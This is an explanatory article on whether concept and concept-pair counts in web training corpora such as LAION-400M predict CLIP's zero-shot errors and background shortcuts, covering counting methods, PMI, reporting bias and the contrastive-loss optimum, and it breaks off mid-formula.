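# Pretraining concept frequency as a predictor of CLIP zero-shot errors and shortcuts

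## CLIP, its web training data, and what it means to predict its errors

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a method for training neural networks to judge how well text fits an image. OpenAI introduced it in 2021 and released several models, and other groups have since trained many more this way. The models learn from hundreds of millions of web images and their accompanying text. They can then sort photos into categories that a user names, without training on labelled examples of them. Accuracy varies widely between categories, and a model that recognises an animal in its usual surroundings may fail to do so elsewhere.

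Several research groups have tried to trace these mistakes to the training data by counting how often a concept, or a pair of concepts, appears in it. A concept here is a thing or attribute that a word names and a photo can show, such as "polar bear", "snow" or "woman". Such counts would be useful if they could predict which mistakes a model will make before anyone collects photos to test for them.

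Predicting CLIP's errors also matters for systems that use CLIP. LLaVA and Molmo, two open systems that answer questions about images, use a CLIP model to encode the images. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) found that some of CLIP's weaknesses carry over to LLaVA. Developers still consider CLIP-type models for this role. For example, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks several versions of MetaCLIP 2, a recent family of these models.

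### How CLIP names what is in a picture

A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a long list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. The model's score for a picture and a phrase is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

CLIP is trained on batches of captioned images. The software scores each image against every caption in the batch, then adjusts both encoders so that the true caption scores higher and the others lower. It does the same for each caption against all the images. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *CLIP*, gives the number of candidate texts for each image as 32,768. The training data doesn't mark which part of an image a caption refers to. If captions that mention polar bears mostly come with pictures of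 snow, snow helps identify the right caption, and the encoders can come to rely on it.

Classification needs no new training. The user writes a phrase for each class, typically "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and the model picks the phrase with the highest score:

predicted class = the *i* for which φ(*x*) · ψ(*yᵢ*) is largest,

where φ(*x*) is the image vector and ψ(*yᵢ*) the vector of the phrase for class *i*, both scaled to length 1. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, call this zero-shot classification.

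OpenAI's instructions for using the code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, contain a small example. The picture is a diagram of CLIP, and the user offers three names. The output is 0.993 for "a diagram", 0.004 for "a dog" and 0.003 for "a cat". These numbers are probabilities that the software derives from the similarities *s* by the formula

*pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*/*T*),

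in which *T*, the temperature, is a small constant. A small *T* magnifies small differences. With *T* at 0.01, a lead of about 0.055 in cosine similarity is enough to make "a diagram" 236 times as probable as "a dog". Where two names nearly tie, then, a slight push from the background can change the answer.

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, they also depend on which names the user offers. OpenAI tested this with portraits and a list that mixed race labels with words such as "criminal" and "animal". The model put about 32.3% of people aged 20 or under into the offensive categories. When OpenAI added "child" to the list, the figure fell to about 8.7%. The same model can therefore have very different error rates on the same photos, so a prediction about its errors has to specify the list of names.

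"Zero-shot" means that the model was given no training examples from the task, but its web data may well include thousands of images of polar bears. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) object to the term because they attribute much of CLIP's success to the presence of the tested concepts in its training data.

### The training corpora

A CLIP model's pretraining corpus is the collection of images and captions it trains on. Seven corpora matter for the research on concept counts. The sizes below are the ones their makers report.

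| Corpus | Image–caption pairs | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | Web images; strict filters and rewritten captions |
| CC-12M | 12.4 million | Web images; looser filters |
| YFCC-15M | about 15 million | Flickr photos with their users' own text |
| LAION-400M | 413 million | Web images that an earlier CLIP model approved |
| LAION-2B | 2.32 billion | The English part of LAION-5B, built in a similar way |
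| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | The best-performing selection from a pool of 12.8 billion pairs |
| OpenAI's corpus | 400 million | Web images and text; not public |

Most of the captions are alt text, a description that a web page stores in case a browser cannot show the image. Screen readers read it to blind users, and search engines use it to index pages. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) also found search keywords and product tags among their captions. People who write such text have no reason to list everything in the picture, so how often a word appears in the captions is only a rough guide to how often the images show what it names.

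The makers of the smaller corpora edited the captions, which changes the concept counts. In *Conceptual Captions*, Sharma and colleagues (2018) extracted CC-3M from billions of web pages and used software to replace proper names with general words, so that "Harrison Ford" became "actor". In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) dropped most of this rewriting for CC-12M, but still replaced people's names with a standard marker in around a quarter of the captions. "Jellyfish" appears 456 times in CC-3M and 2,901 times in CC-12M, while "pokemon" goes from 1 to 8,615. The looser filters made the captions somewhat less accurate. Raters judged that 76.6% of a sample of 100 CC-12M captions fitted their images well, against 90.3% reported for CC-3M.

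YFCC-15M is a selection from *YFCC100M* (2015), a collection that includes 99.2 million photos that Flickr users uploaded between 2004 and 2014. *Democratizing Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) compares two different selections that are both called YFCC-15M, one by OpenAI and one by the makers of DeCLIP, a later model. English words make up about 72% of the text in OpenAI's version and 92% in the other. Anyone who relates concept counts to the errors of a "YFCC-15M" model has to check which version it trained on.

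The larger open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, built two of them, LAION-400M and LAION-5B. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, took images with alt text, discarded very short texts and very small files, and scored each remaining pair with OpenAI's CLIP. They dropped every pair with a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. For English pairs in LAION-5B the cut-off was 0.28, and the similarity filter removed around 90% of 50 billion candidates. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, published their whole pool of 12.8 billion pairs so that others could try different filters on it. Their own best selection, DataComp-1B, also relies partly on CLIP scores.

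*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes how an OpenAI model is used to filter the image-text pairs that a new CLIP model trains on. The data is therefore less independent of the models than it may look. If the OpenAI model gave low scores to photos of polar bears on grass, some of those photos may never have entered the corpus, and a low count would partly reflect that model's scoring.

OpenAI has never released the data it trained CLIP on. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the company searched for image-text pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. This cap limits how often very common concepts appear, and LAION-400M has no equivalent. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) describes MetaCLIP, a later project that imitates the procedure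 on Common Crawl data. Researchers studying OpenAI's models can use counts from LAION or MetaCLIP data instead, but nobody outside the company can check how closely they match the counts in OpenAI's data. To make a direct comparison, Qu and Xie had to train their own version of LLaVA around a model trained on LAION-400M.

The choice of training corpus affects accuracy even when everything else stays the same. Accuracy is usually measured on ImageNet, a benchmark of photos in 1,000 classes. Gadre and colleagues compared models with the same design (ViT-L/14, a fairly large image encoder) and the same training compute. Their ImageNet accuracy was 72.8% with LAION-400M, 73.1% with LAION-2B, 75.5% with OpenAI's corpus and 79.2% with DataComp-1B. LAION-2B is more than five times the size of LAION-400M, but accuracy with it was only 0.3 points higher.

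Even open corpora change over time. LAION and DataComp distribute captions and links, while the images stay on the websites that host them. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) used DataComp's smallest pool but could recover only 8.77 million of its 12.8 million pairs. LAION-5B went offline in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher reported links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) reissued it the following August as Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. Dead links have little effect on caption counts, but anyone counting what the images show can now examine only some of the images the models were trained on.

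### Weak classes and shortcuts

"Error" here can mean either poor performance on a class as a whole or dependence on a shortcut. As an example of the first, OpenAI reported that CLIP struggles to tell apart car models, aircraft variants and flower species. A shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, is a feature that appears with a class in the training data, is not part of the class, and changes the model's answer. Snow could be a shortcut for polar bears, but white fur could not, because it is part of the bear, however often "white" and "polar bear" appear in the same caption.

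Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, measured the polar bear case. They sorted animal photos by background and had a small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M choose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names for each photo. It correctly identified 97.62% of the polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. The researchers selected classes and backgrounds by looking for differences in this same model's accuracy, so the difference would probably be somewhat smaller on new photos. The grass and snow photos may also differ in other ways, such as the distance to the animal.

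A single accuracy figure for the class would hide most of this. If nine in ten test photos show snow, the model scores about 95% on polar bears. For dung beetles, accuracy is low and also varies widely with the setting. The model recognised 56.92% of the beetles on bare earth and 17.02% of those on a person's hand. How often "dung beetle" appears in the corpus might explain the low accuracy on bare earth, but explaining the gap between the two settings requires knowing what the beetles appear with.

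Shortcuts produce two kinds of mistake. A miss occurs when an object appears outside its usual context and the model fails to identify it, such as when it labels a polar bear on grass as some other animal. A false alarm occurs when the model labels a photo with an object that is absent because the object's usual context is present, such as "polar bear" for an empty snowy field. Every photo in the test by Wang and colleagues contains the animal in question, so the gaps they found are evidence of misses. Finding false alarms requires photos of the context alone, such as empty snow. Qu and Xie found something similar to a false alarm in LLaVA, which tended to answer "Yes" to questions about concepts that often occur together, whatever the correct answer was.

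### What a forecast would have to name

People now find shortcuts mainly by building test sets, which can only expose the shortcuts their makers thought to look for. Wang and colleagues argue that the older sets are also limited because their makers designed them around the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet, while CLIP learns from different data and can learn different shortcuts. OpenAI reported that CLIP closed up to 75% of the "robustness gap" on tests of this older kind, but that result doesn't show what CLIP has learned from the web.

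Nobody can test CLIP on every combination of class and caption word. Pairing Qu and Xie's vocabulary of 21,718 words common in LAION-400M captions with ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives more than 21 million combinations. Many make no sense as pictures, but the sensible ones are still far more than anyone could photograph and label. Wang and colleagues labelled backgrounds by hand from a list of 14 and ended up with 45 animal classes and 13,100 photos. A computer, however, can count word pairs in captions for the whole vocabulary. If the counts identified the few hundred combinations most likely to cause errors, testers could start with those.

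To be useful, a forecast has to name the class, the feature and the direction of the error before anyone tests the model. "CLIP does worse on unusual backgrounds" is too vague. "This model will recognise polar bears less often on grass than on snow" and "this model will answer 'polar bear' more often for empty snowfields than for empty meadows" are specific enough for a test to prove them wrong. The forecast has to come first because anyone searching millions of image-text pairs afterwards can find a count that seems to explain almost any failure.

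A fair trial also includes pairs that the forecast marks as safe. A method that flags every common pairing would catch the polar bear, but it would also flag thousands of harmless pairings, so it wouldn't help testers.

The direction of an error is the hardest part to predict from a count. The number of captions that contain both "polar bear" and "snow" is equally compatible with CLIP missing polar bears on grass, falsely detecting them in snow, both, or neither. Comparing that number with the total for each term helps a little. If a large share of polar bear captions mention snow but only a tiny share of snow captions mention polar bears, that would suggest misses are more likely than false alarms. Only experiments can show whether CLIP's errors follow these proportions.

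## How concepts and concept pairs are counted in captions and images

Nobody has labelled everything that appears in LAION-400M, so researchers have to estimate how often it contains polar bears or snow. They can search the captions, which takes little compute, but people who write captions leave things out. They can also run a recognition model over the images, but this requires storing terabytes of pictures, and the model makes mistakes. Caption counts also depend on which name is searched for, since "ATM" appears in LAION's captions ten times as often as "cash machine".

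### Counting single concepts

Udandarao and colleagues searched both captions and images for 4,029 concepts, which they took from 27 datasets for testing image models. Most of the concepts are objects, but some are actions, such as "brushing teeth", or places, such as "abbey".

For the captions, they first lemmatised the words, reducing each one to its dictionary form, so that "bears" counts as "bear". They then built an inverted index, which lists every caption that contains a given word. The number of captions listed is the word's count. For a name of several words, they looked up each word separately and kept the captions that appeared on every list. The words don't have to be adjacent, so a caption like "snake on the road at night" would count towards "night snake", an ImageNet class. The search also misses synonyms, so a caption with "Panthera tigris" but not "tiger" adds nothing to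 the count for "tiger".

For the images, the team used RAM++, a model that takes a photo and a list of concepts and estimates the probability that the photo shows each one. To help the model, they used GPT-4 to write a short description of every concept, describing the tench, for example, as a freshwater fish with a greenish or brownish body and reddish fins. They chose RAM++ after comparing it with CLIP and the object detector OWL-v2, which both did worse on fine-grained classes. They counted a concept as present only if its probability was at least 0.7, because thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 let in too many wrong images. The stricter threshold also excludes some correct images.

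A tagging model can also have shortcuts. If RAM++ relied on snow to recognise polar bears, it would miss some bears on grass, making the link between bears and snow in the corpus look stronger than it is. Tagging with a model other than CLIP reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

In the last step, Udandarao and colleagues computed their main count for each concept, which is the number of training examples in which the caption names the concept and RAM++ also finds it in the image. This excludes many captions that use the word in another sense, but it also excludes every image that shows the concept when the caption doesn't name it.

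The work is slow at this scale. On a single machine, tagging LAION-400M would take 2,070 hours and indexing its captions 7,200 hours.

### Synonyms and other senses

In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) counted concepts using only the captions. The text of LAION-400M takes up about 60 gigabytes, compared with roughly 10 terabytes for the whole dataset. They focused on finding all the names of a concept and discarding captions where those names mean something else.

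They first asked ChatGPT for common names for each concept, such as "Panthera tigris" for "tiger". A program then found every caption that contained one of the names. Retrieving 400 million captions from LAION-2B for the 1,000 ImageNet classes took five hours.

Many of those captions are about something else. For example, a search for "tiger" also finds captions about tiger sharks and the golfer Tiger Woods. Parashar and colleagues therefore gave Llama-2, an open language model, each caption with a definition of the concept and asked whether the word in the caption referred to that concept. They counted only the captions that passed. To check the filter, they downloaded 32 image–text pairs per concept and adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the retrieved examples were correct. The wording of the definitions mattered for words such as "Samoyed", which can mean a dog breed (the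 ImageNet class) or a people of northwestern Siberia.

This check covers only the captions that the search found, so it can't show how many tiger photos have captions that contain none of the names, such as "our day at the zoo".

Udandarao and colleagues had no comparable filter for word senses in the captions, although their image check does some of this filtering. They found many ambiguous names among their most frequent concepts, including "watch", "bear", "fly", "bar" and "park", as well as very broad ones, such as "dog", which covers dozens of breeds that ImageNet treats as separate classes. They suspect that such names explain why accuracy dips for some of the most frequent concepts in the smaller corpora.

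Ambiguity distorts counts of pairs more than counts of single concepts, because a word used in the wrong sense also appears alongside other words related to that sense. Captions about Tiger Woods would make "tiger" and "golf" look strongly linked, although few photos show the animal on a golf course. Someone using the counts to predict shortcuts might then waste effort testing for one between tigers and golf courses.

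### Counting pairs

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the two main methods for counting pairs, adapted from Udandarao and colleagues. It uses 945 nouns from the captions of two photo collections. An object counts as present in a training example only if the caption names it and RAM++ finds it in the image, and a combination counts only if all its objects pass both tests. The paper covers only tangible objects because actions and styles are harder to tag reliably.

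Qu and Xie counted words in captions without checking the images. They removed very common function words such as "the", lemmatised the rest, and kept the 21,718 words with a frequency above 10,000 in LAION-400M. These words form about 236 million possible pairs. Because each concept is a single word, they matched each ImageNet class by the last word of its name, so "king charles spaniel" became "spaniel". Likewise, "polar bear" becomes "bear", so the count for "bear" and "snow" includes brown bears and teddy bears as well as polar bears.

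A raw pair count mostly reflects how common the two words are. "Black" appears in so many captions that it occurs often with almost everything. Qu and Xie therefore used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the number of joint captions with the number to expect if the two words had nothing to do with each other:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = ln [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) · *p*(*b*)) ] = ln [ *n*(*a*, *b*) · *N* / (*n*(*a*) · *n*(*b*)) ].

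Here *N* is the number of captions in the corpus, *n*(*a*) is the number that contain word *a*, and *n*(*a*, *b*) is the number that contain both *a* and *b*. Each probability *p* is the corresponding count divided by *N*.

In an invented corpus of 400 million captions, one word appears in 40,000 captions and another in 2 million, or 0.5% of the total. If the words were independent, the second would also appear in 0.5% of the first word's 40,000 captions, or 200. If both words actually appear together in 6,000 captions, the pair occurs 30 times as often as expected, and its PMI is ln 30 = 3.4. If they appear together in only 20, the pair occurs a tenth as often as expected, and its PMI is ln 0.1 = −2.3. A PMI of zero means the words occur together as often as chance predicts.

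PMI is the same whichever word comes first, so it can't hint at the direction of an error the way comparing shares can. In the example with 6,000 joint captions, 15% of the captions with the rare word also contain the common word, but only 0.3% of the captions with the common word also contain the rare one.

### An unusual formula

The formulas that Qu and Xie print differ from the standard definition. They divide the counts by the size of the vocabulary instead of the number of captions. With *K* = 21,718 words, their versions are

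*p*(*a*) = *n*(*a*) / *K* and *p*(*a*, *b*) = *n*(*a*, *b*) / [*K*(*K* − 1)/2].

These are not true probabilities. The word in 40,000 captions would get a value of 1.84. The effect on PMI is harmless, however. Substituting them into the definition gives

ln [ *n*(*a*, *b*) / (*n*(*a*) · *n*(*b*)) ] + ln [ 2*K* / (*K* − 1) ],

whereas the standard formula gives

ln [ *n*(*a*, *b*) / (*n*(*a*) · *n*(*b*)) ] + ln *N*.

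The first term is the same in both, and the second doesn't depend on the words. For 400 million captions, the printed formula therefore lowers every PMI by 19.81 − 0.69, or about 19.1. The two invented pairs would score −15.7 and −21.4 instead of 3.4 and −2.3. This shift doesn't change their order, the distance between them, or any correlation between PMI and accuracy. It matters only when reading a single value, because the sign no longer shows whether the pair is more or less common than chance.

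### Rare words and zero counts

PMI is least reliable for rare words. Two unrelated words that each appear in 12,000 of the 400 million captions, just above Qu and Xie's cut-off, would share 0.36 captions on average. About 70% of such pairs would share none, so a count of zero would mean very little. Five shared captions would give a PMI of 2.6, but a single online shop could produce them by reusing one caption for five product photos.

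A zero count also breaks the formula, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Qu and Xie therefore smooth the counts before the calculation, adding 1 to each pair count and 10,000 to each single-word count. The table applies the smoothed formula to invented pairs in a corpus of 400 million captions. It leaves out the matching adjustment to the totals, which would shift all pairs equally.

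| Captions with each word | Expected together | Observed together | PMI | PMI after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 and 2 million | 200 | 6,000 | 3.40 | 3.17 |
| 40,000 and 2 million | 200 | 20 | −2.30 | −2.48 |
| 40,000 and 2 million | 200 | 0 | minus infinity | −5.53 |
| 12,000 and 12,000 | 0.36 | 0 | minus infinity | −0.19 |
| 12,000 and 12,000 | 0.36 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| 2 million and 2 million | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

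Smoothing gives different scores to the two pairs that have no joint captions. The pair expected to have 200 by chance scores −5.53, because finding none is strong evidence that the words appear together less often than chance predicts. The pair expected to have less than one scores close to zero. Unlike the unusual formula, smoothing can change the ranking. Before smoothing, the pair of rare words with one joint caption scores higher than the pair of common words with 20,000, but afterwards it scores lower. Choosing different numbers to add would change how some rare pairs rank.

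The cut-off at 10,000 excludes the worst of these cases, and with them many of the concepts that CLIP has seen least. Udandarao and colleagues kept 290 of the rarest concepts on their list for a test set, with a median count of 97.5 in LAION-400M. If a concept appears in 100 captions and a background word in 2 million, the expected number of captions containing both is 0.5, which is too few for any formula to give a reliable measure of association.

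Zero counts are also doubtful for single concepts. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M got 60.4% of test images right for concepts with a count of zero and 58.9% for those with counts of 1 to 10. Many of the zero-count concepts were probably in the corpus but went uncounted because they had to match in both the caption and the image. Udandarao and colleagues therefore leave zero counts out of their main analysis. Zero counts seem more accurate in the much smaller CC-3M, since one model trained on it scored 5.1% on concepts with a count of zero and 13.9% on those with counts of 1 to 10.

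### Captions that do not match their images

Udandarao and colleagues searched captions and images separately, so they could also measure how often the two disagree. They called an image-caption pair misaligned if the concepts found in the caption and those found in the image had none in common. The share of misaligned pairs ranged from about 5% to 36% across five corpora. For four of the corpora, they also judged 200 random pairs by hand.

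| Corpus | Misaligned according to the program | Misaligned according to human judges |
|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| CC-12M | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| LAION-400M | 5.3% | 7.0% |

Differences of this size between the two columns could easily be due to chance with samples of 200. YFCC-15M does worst because Flickr users often describe the occasion instead of what the photo shows. LAION-400M probably does best because of its CLIP filter.

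The low misalignment rate for LAION-400M means that few captions are unrelated to their images, but it is very little evidence of how many captions are incomplete. An image and its caption count as aligned if they share just one concept. A photo of a polar bear on snow with the caption "polar bear" is therefore aligned, although a caption search for "snow" would miss it. The human judges would also have accepted this caption, because they were checking whether captions were irrelevant to the image.

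### What people leave out

Captions are systematically incomplete because people tend not to mention what is obvious, a habit linguists call reporting bias. The phrase "people murder" is more likely to appear in written text than "people breathe", although breathing is far more common. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studies this habit in image captions and explains it with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers try to say as much as the listener needs and no more. Someone who posts a photo from a match writes "at the game today!" and doesn't say how many people are in it.

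One study searched the captions of LAION-2B for words that express position, number, negation and time, then checked 100 examples of each kind by hand, because a phrase like "right of" can have another meaning, as in "right of way". Number words appeared in 8.8% of captions, but only an estimated 1.7% of captions used them to count something visible in the image. Position words appeared in 0.3% and described a visible position in 0.1%. The corresponding figures were 0.8% and 0.1% for negation, and 0.9% and 0.2% for time. By comparison, the word "black" appeared in 3.2% of captions and "white" in 3%.

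A caption count can be too high because captions include words whose meaning the image doesn't show, or too low because they omit things the image does show. What people omit also depends on their instructions. When annotators described the same photos under more demanding instructions, their captions contained two to three times as many examples of counting and position.

Kamath and colleagues' explanation applies especially well to backgrounds, which they did not count. A caption usually names the main object because that is what the photo is of. Mentioning the setting is optional, and people have the least reason to do so when the setting is what everybody expects. For example, they have more reason to mention that a polar bear is standing on grass than that it is standing on snow.

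Counting concept pairs in captions can misrepresent how often they appear in images, because people mention some backgrounds less often than others. Suppose 10,000 photos have captions that say "polar bear", and 9,000 of the photos show snow and 1,000 show grass. If people mention the snow 5% of the time and the grass 30% of the time, the captions contain 450 mentions of snow and 300 of grass. The ratio of snow to grass is then nine to one in the images but three to two in the captions.

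PMI corrects for some of this. If people left out "snow" equally often in all snowy photos, the total count for "snow" and its joint count with "polar bear" would shrink by the same factor, and PMI wouldn't change. But PMI is too low if they leave it out more often for polar bears than for other subjects, as Grice's account predicts. For example, if they mention snow in 5% of polar bear photos but in 30% of snowy photos overall, the pair's PMI is too low by ln 6, or about 1.8. The error is largest for the most predictable backgrounds, which are also the most likely to become shortcuts.

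Wiedemer and colleagues looked for test examples whose combination of objects had never occurred in the training data. These made up 17% to 44% of the examples in the task that starts from a caption, depending on the corpus, and 89% to 98% in the task that starts from an image. They attribute the difference to background objects, which captions mention inconsistently. Many of these supposedly new combinations may well have appeared in training images whose captions left out some of the objects.

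Requiring a match in both caption and image therefore helps with ambiguous names but misses backgrounds that the caption doesn't mention. In the polar bear example, it would find at most the 450 photos whose captions mention snow. A better count for backgrounds would take the object from the caption and the setting from the image, which would find all 9,000. RAM++ can tag the setting, since it covers scenes as well as objects. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for people, combining perceived gender from the image with words from the caption.

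### Counting in a different corpus from the one the model saw

Even an accurate count may describe different data from what the model was trained on, and dead links are one reason. Girrbach and colleagues worked with a copy of LAION-400M from September 2022 that still had 90.7% of the original pairs. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, tried about a million addresses from the 2024 reissue of LAION-5B and retrieved 46% of the images. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, had tried 372 million DataComp addresses by April 2026 and could still download 76% of them.

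Losses on this scale would matter little if they were random, because all the counts in the PMI formula would shrink by the same fraction and the result would stay the same. Rare pairs, however, could still disappear. If 46% of images survive, a pair that originally occurred three times has about a 16% chance of being lost completely.

There is some evidence that images go missing nearly at random. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared 1,000 images from DataComp's pool that its researchers could download with 1,000 that they couldn't. On average, the missing images were larger, had more detectable faces and matched their captions better, but the differences were slight. The comparison did not cover particular concepts, so photos from old wildlife sites, for example, may still have disappeared faster than product photos.

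Udandarao and colleagues compared concept frequencies across four corpora and found correlations from 0.63 to 0.97. They conclude that web datasets have much the same mix of concepts however people collect and filter them, which is the basis for using LAION as a stand-in for OpenAI's unreleased data. That similarity would also explain why Parashar and colleagues, who counted concepts in LAION, found that models trained on private data struggled with the same rare classes.

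The correlations are lowest for LAION-400M, at 0.63 with CC-3M, 0.74 with CC-12M and 0.76 with YFCC-15M. With a correlation of 0.63, a straight-line fit from one corpus accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other. That is enough to tell common concepts from rare ones, but not to rank two concepts of similar frequency.

The other three values also can't all be correct for a single list of concepts. CC-3M and CC-12M correlate at 0.96 and 0.97 with YFCC-15M but at only 0.79 with each other, and two quantities that correlate this strongly with a third must correlate with each other at roughly 0.86 or more. Perhaps the comparisons used different subsets of concepts, or one of the numbers is wrong. Either way, the exact values are less reliable than the general pattern.

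OpenAI's cap on the number of images per search query probably left rare concepts as rare as before. In MetaCLIP, which uses the same cap, Parashar and colleagues found that the average query yielded only about 1,200 images and that more than half yielded fewer than 50. The cap also did not separate concepts that often appear together, since images found with the query "keyboard" often contain a mouse and a computer too.

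All these correlations concern single concepts, but a forecast of shortcuts depends on how concepts are combined. Two corpora could contain polar bears and snow equally often and still differ in how often the two appear together. The best evidence on pairs is indirect. Qu and Xie found that PMI from LAION-400M correlated with LLaVA's accuracy almost equally strongly whether its image encoder was trained on LAION-400M or on OpenAI's data. This suggests that the two corpora don't pair concepts in very different ways, but the result is an average over many questions, so the counts for any particular pair could still differ.

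## Why training counts should affect CLIP's scores

Counts from the training data can predict CLIP's errors only if training makes the model's scores depend on them. CLIP's loss function gives a reason to expect this dependence for pairs of concepts. It also gives a reason to expect that scores won't depend on the counts of single concepts, at least in a model with unlimited data and capacity.

### The score that minimises the loss

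Write *s*(*x*, *t*) for the cosine similarity of image *x* and caption *t* divided by the temperature, φ(*x*) · ψ(*t*)/*T*. For a batch of *N* image–caption pairs, training adjusts the encoders to make this quantity small:

*L* = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ ( ln [ exp *s*(*xᵢ*, *tᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp *s*(*xᵢ*, *tⱼ*) ] + ln [ exp *s*(*xᵢ*, *tᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp *s*(*xⱼ*, *tᵢ*) ] ).

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the true caption of image *i* among all captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the true image of caption *i* among all images in the batch.

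The score that minimises a loss of this kind was worked out by van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. They wanted to predict later parts of a signal, such as speech, from earlier parts, but their argument also applies to choosing a caption for an image. Suppose one of *N* captions really belongs to image *x*, and the others come from the corpus at random. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption *i* is the real one is

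[ *p*(*tᵢ* | *x*) / *p*(*tᵢ*) ] / Σⱼ [ *p*(*tⱼ* | *x*) / *p*(*tⱼ*) ].

The model's own probability for caption *i* is exp *s*(*x*, *tᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp *s*(*x*, *tⱼ*). The loss is lowest when the two agree, which happens when exp *s*(*x*, *t*) is proportional to *p*(*t* | *x*)/*p*(*t*). That ratio equals *p*(*x*, *t*)/(*p*(*x*) · *p*(*t*)), so the best possible score is

*s*\*(*x*, *t*) = ln [ *p*(*x*, *t*) / (*p*(*x*) · *p*(*t*)) ] + constant.

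The batch size doesn't affect this result. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) gives the same optimum for CLIP's two-way loss. This optimum is the PMI of a whole image and a whole caption, whereas Qu and Xie computed the PMI of two words.

The optimum of the contrastive loss describes differences between scores better than their absolute size. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows that the one-directional loss does not give a consistent estimate of mutual information, the average PMI over all true pairs, and proposes a correction. Zero-shot classification needs only the differences, because it compares the scores of several captions for one image.

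### A class's own frequency cancels

Suppose "brown bear" is ten times as common in the captions as "polar bear", and a blurred photo fits either animal equally well. Someone guessing the photo's caption should say "brown bear", the more common caption. In CLIP's training, however, "brown bear" is also a wrong candidate for other images ten times as often. Dividing by *p*(*t*) removes the advantage of being common, so at the optimum the two captions score the same.

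To turn the scores into the actual probabilities of the labels, Uesaka and colleagues add the logarithm of each class's probability. This restores the advantage of the more common class, giving "brown bear" an extra ln 10 = 2.3 in this example. Zero-shot classification leaves that term out, so an ideal CLIP model would have no bias towards common class names.

If real models do worse on rare classes, the cause must be something that the ideal case leaves out. The most obvious cause is limited data. A model trained on 100 captioned photos of an animal has a much poorer estimate of what the animal looks like than one trained on 100,000. Training can also stop short of the optimum, since gradual adjustments to a deep network aren't guaranteed to reach it.

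The other possible reason is CLIP's limited capacity. The ideal scores form a table with a row for every image and a column for every caption. Uesaka and colleagues point out that if CLIP's vectors have *d* entries, it can reproduce this table exactly only if the table's rank, the number of independent patterns needed to build it, is at most *d* + 1. The web surely contains more patterns than the several hundred entries in a CLIP vector. *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2023) similarly proves that multimodal contrastive learning amounts to a low-rank approximation of the table of image–text co-occurrences. Because the loss is an average over training examples, a model with too little capacity reduces it most by fitting common patterns, and errors on rare concepts increase it least.

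Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that a model with two separate encoders, like CLIP, can approximate any joint distribution of images and texts as closely as desired. This is compatible with the earlier result, despite seeming to contradict it, because a closer approximation may need longer vectors, and any particular CLIP model has vectors of fixed length. Stuart and Wolf also set aside finite data and the difficulty of training.

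It is unclear how much the length of the vectors matters in practice. Uesaka and colleagues trained models on CC-3M that represent each image and text by a weighted set of vectors, and used a non-linear function to compare these sets, which isn't subject to the rank limit. Average zero-shot accuracy on 13 benchmarks was 27.0%, compared with 27.3% for a version with a linear function, which is subject to the limit. For small models trained on a small corpus, something other than rank seems to have limited accuracy.

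### Associations do not cancel

To choose between classes A and B, CLIP compares their scores for the same image. At the optimum, *p*(*x*) and the constant drop out of the difference, leaving

*s*\*(*x*, A) − *s*\*(*x*, B) = ln [ *p*(*x* | A) / *p*(*x* | B) ].

This margin is a log-likelihood ratio: it measures how much more often such an image occurs with caption A than with caption B. If the object's appearance and the background are independent once the class is known, the margin splits into two parts:

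margin = ln [ *p*(object's appearance | A) / *p*(object's appearance | B) ] + ln [ *p* / *p* ].

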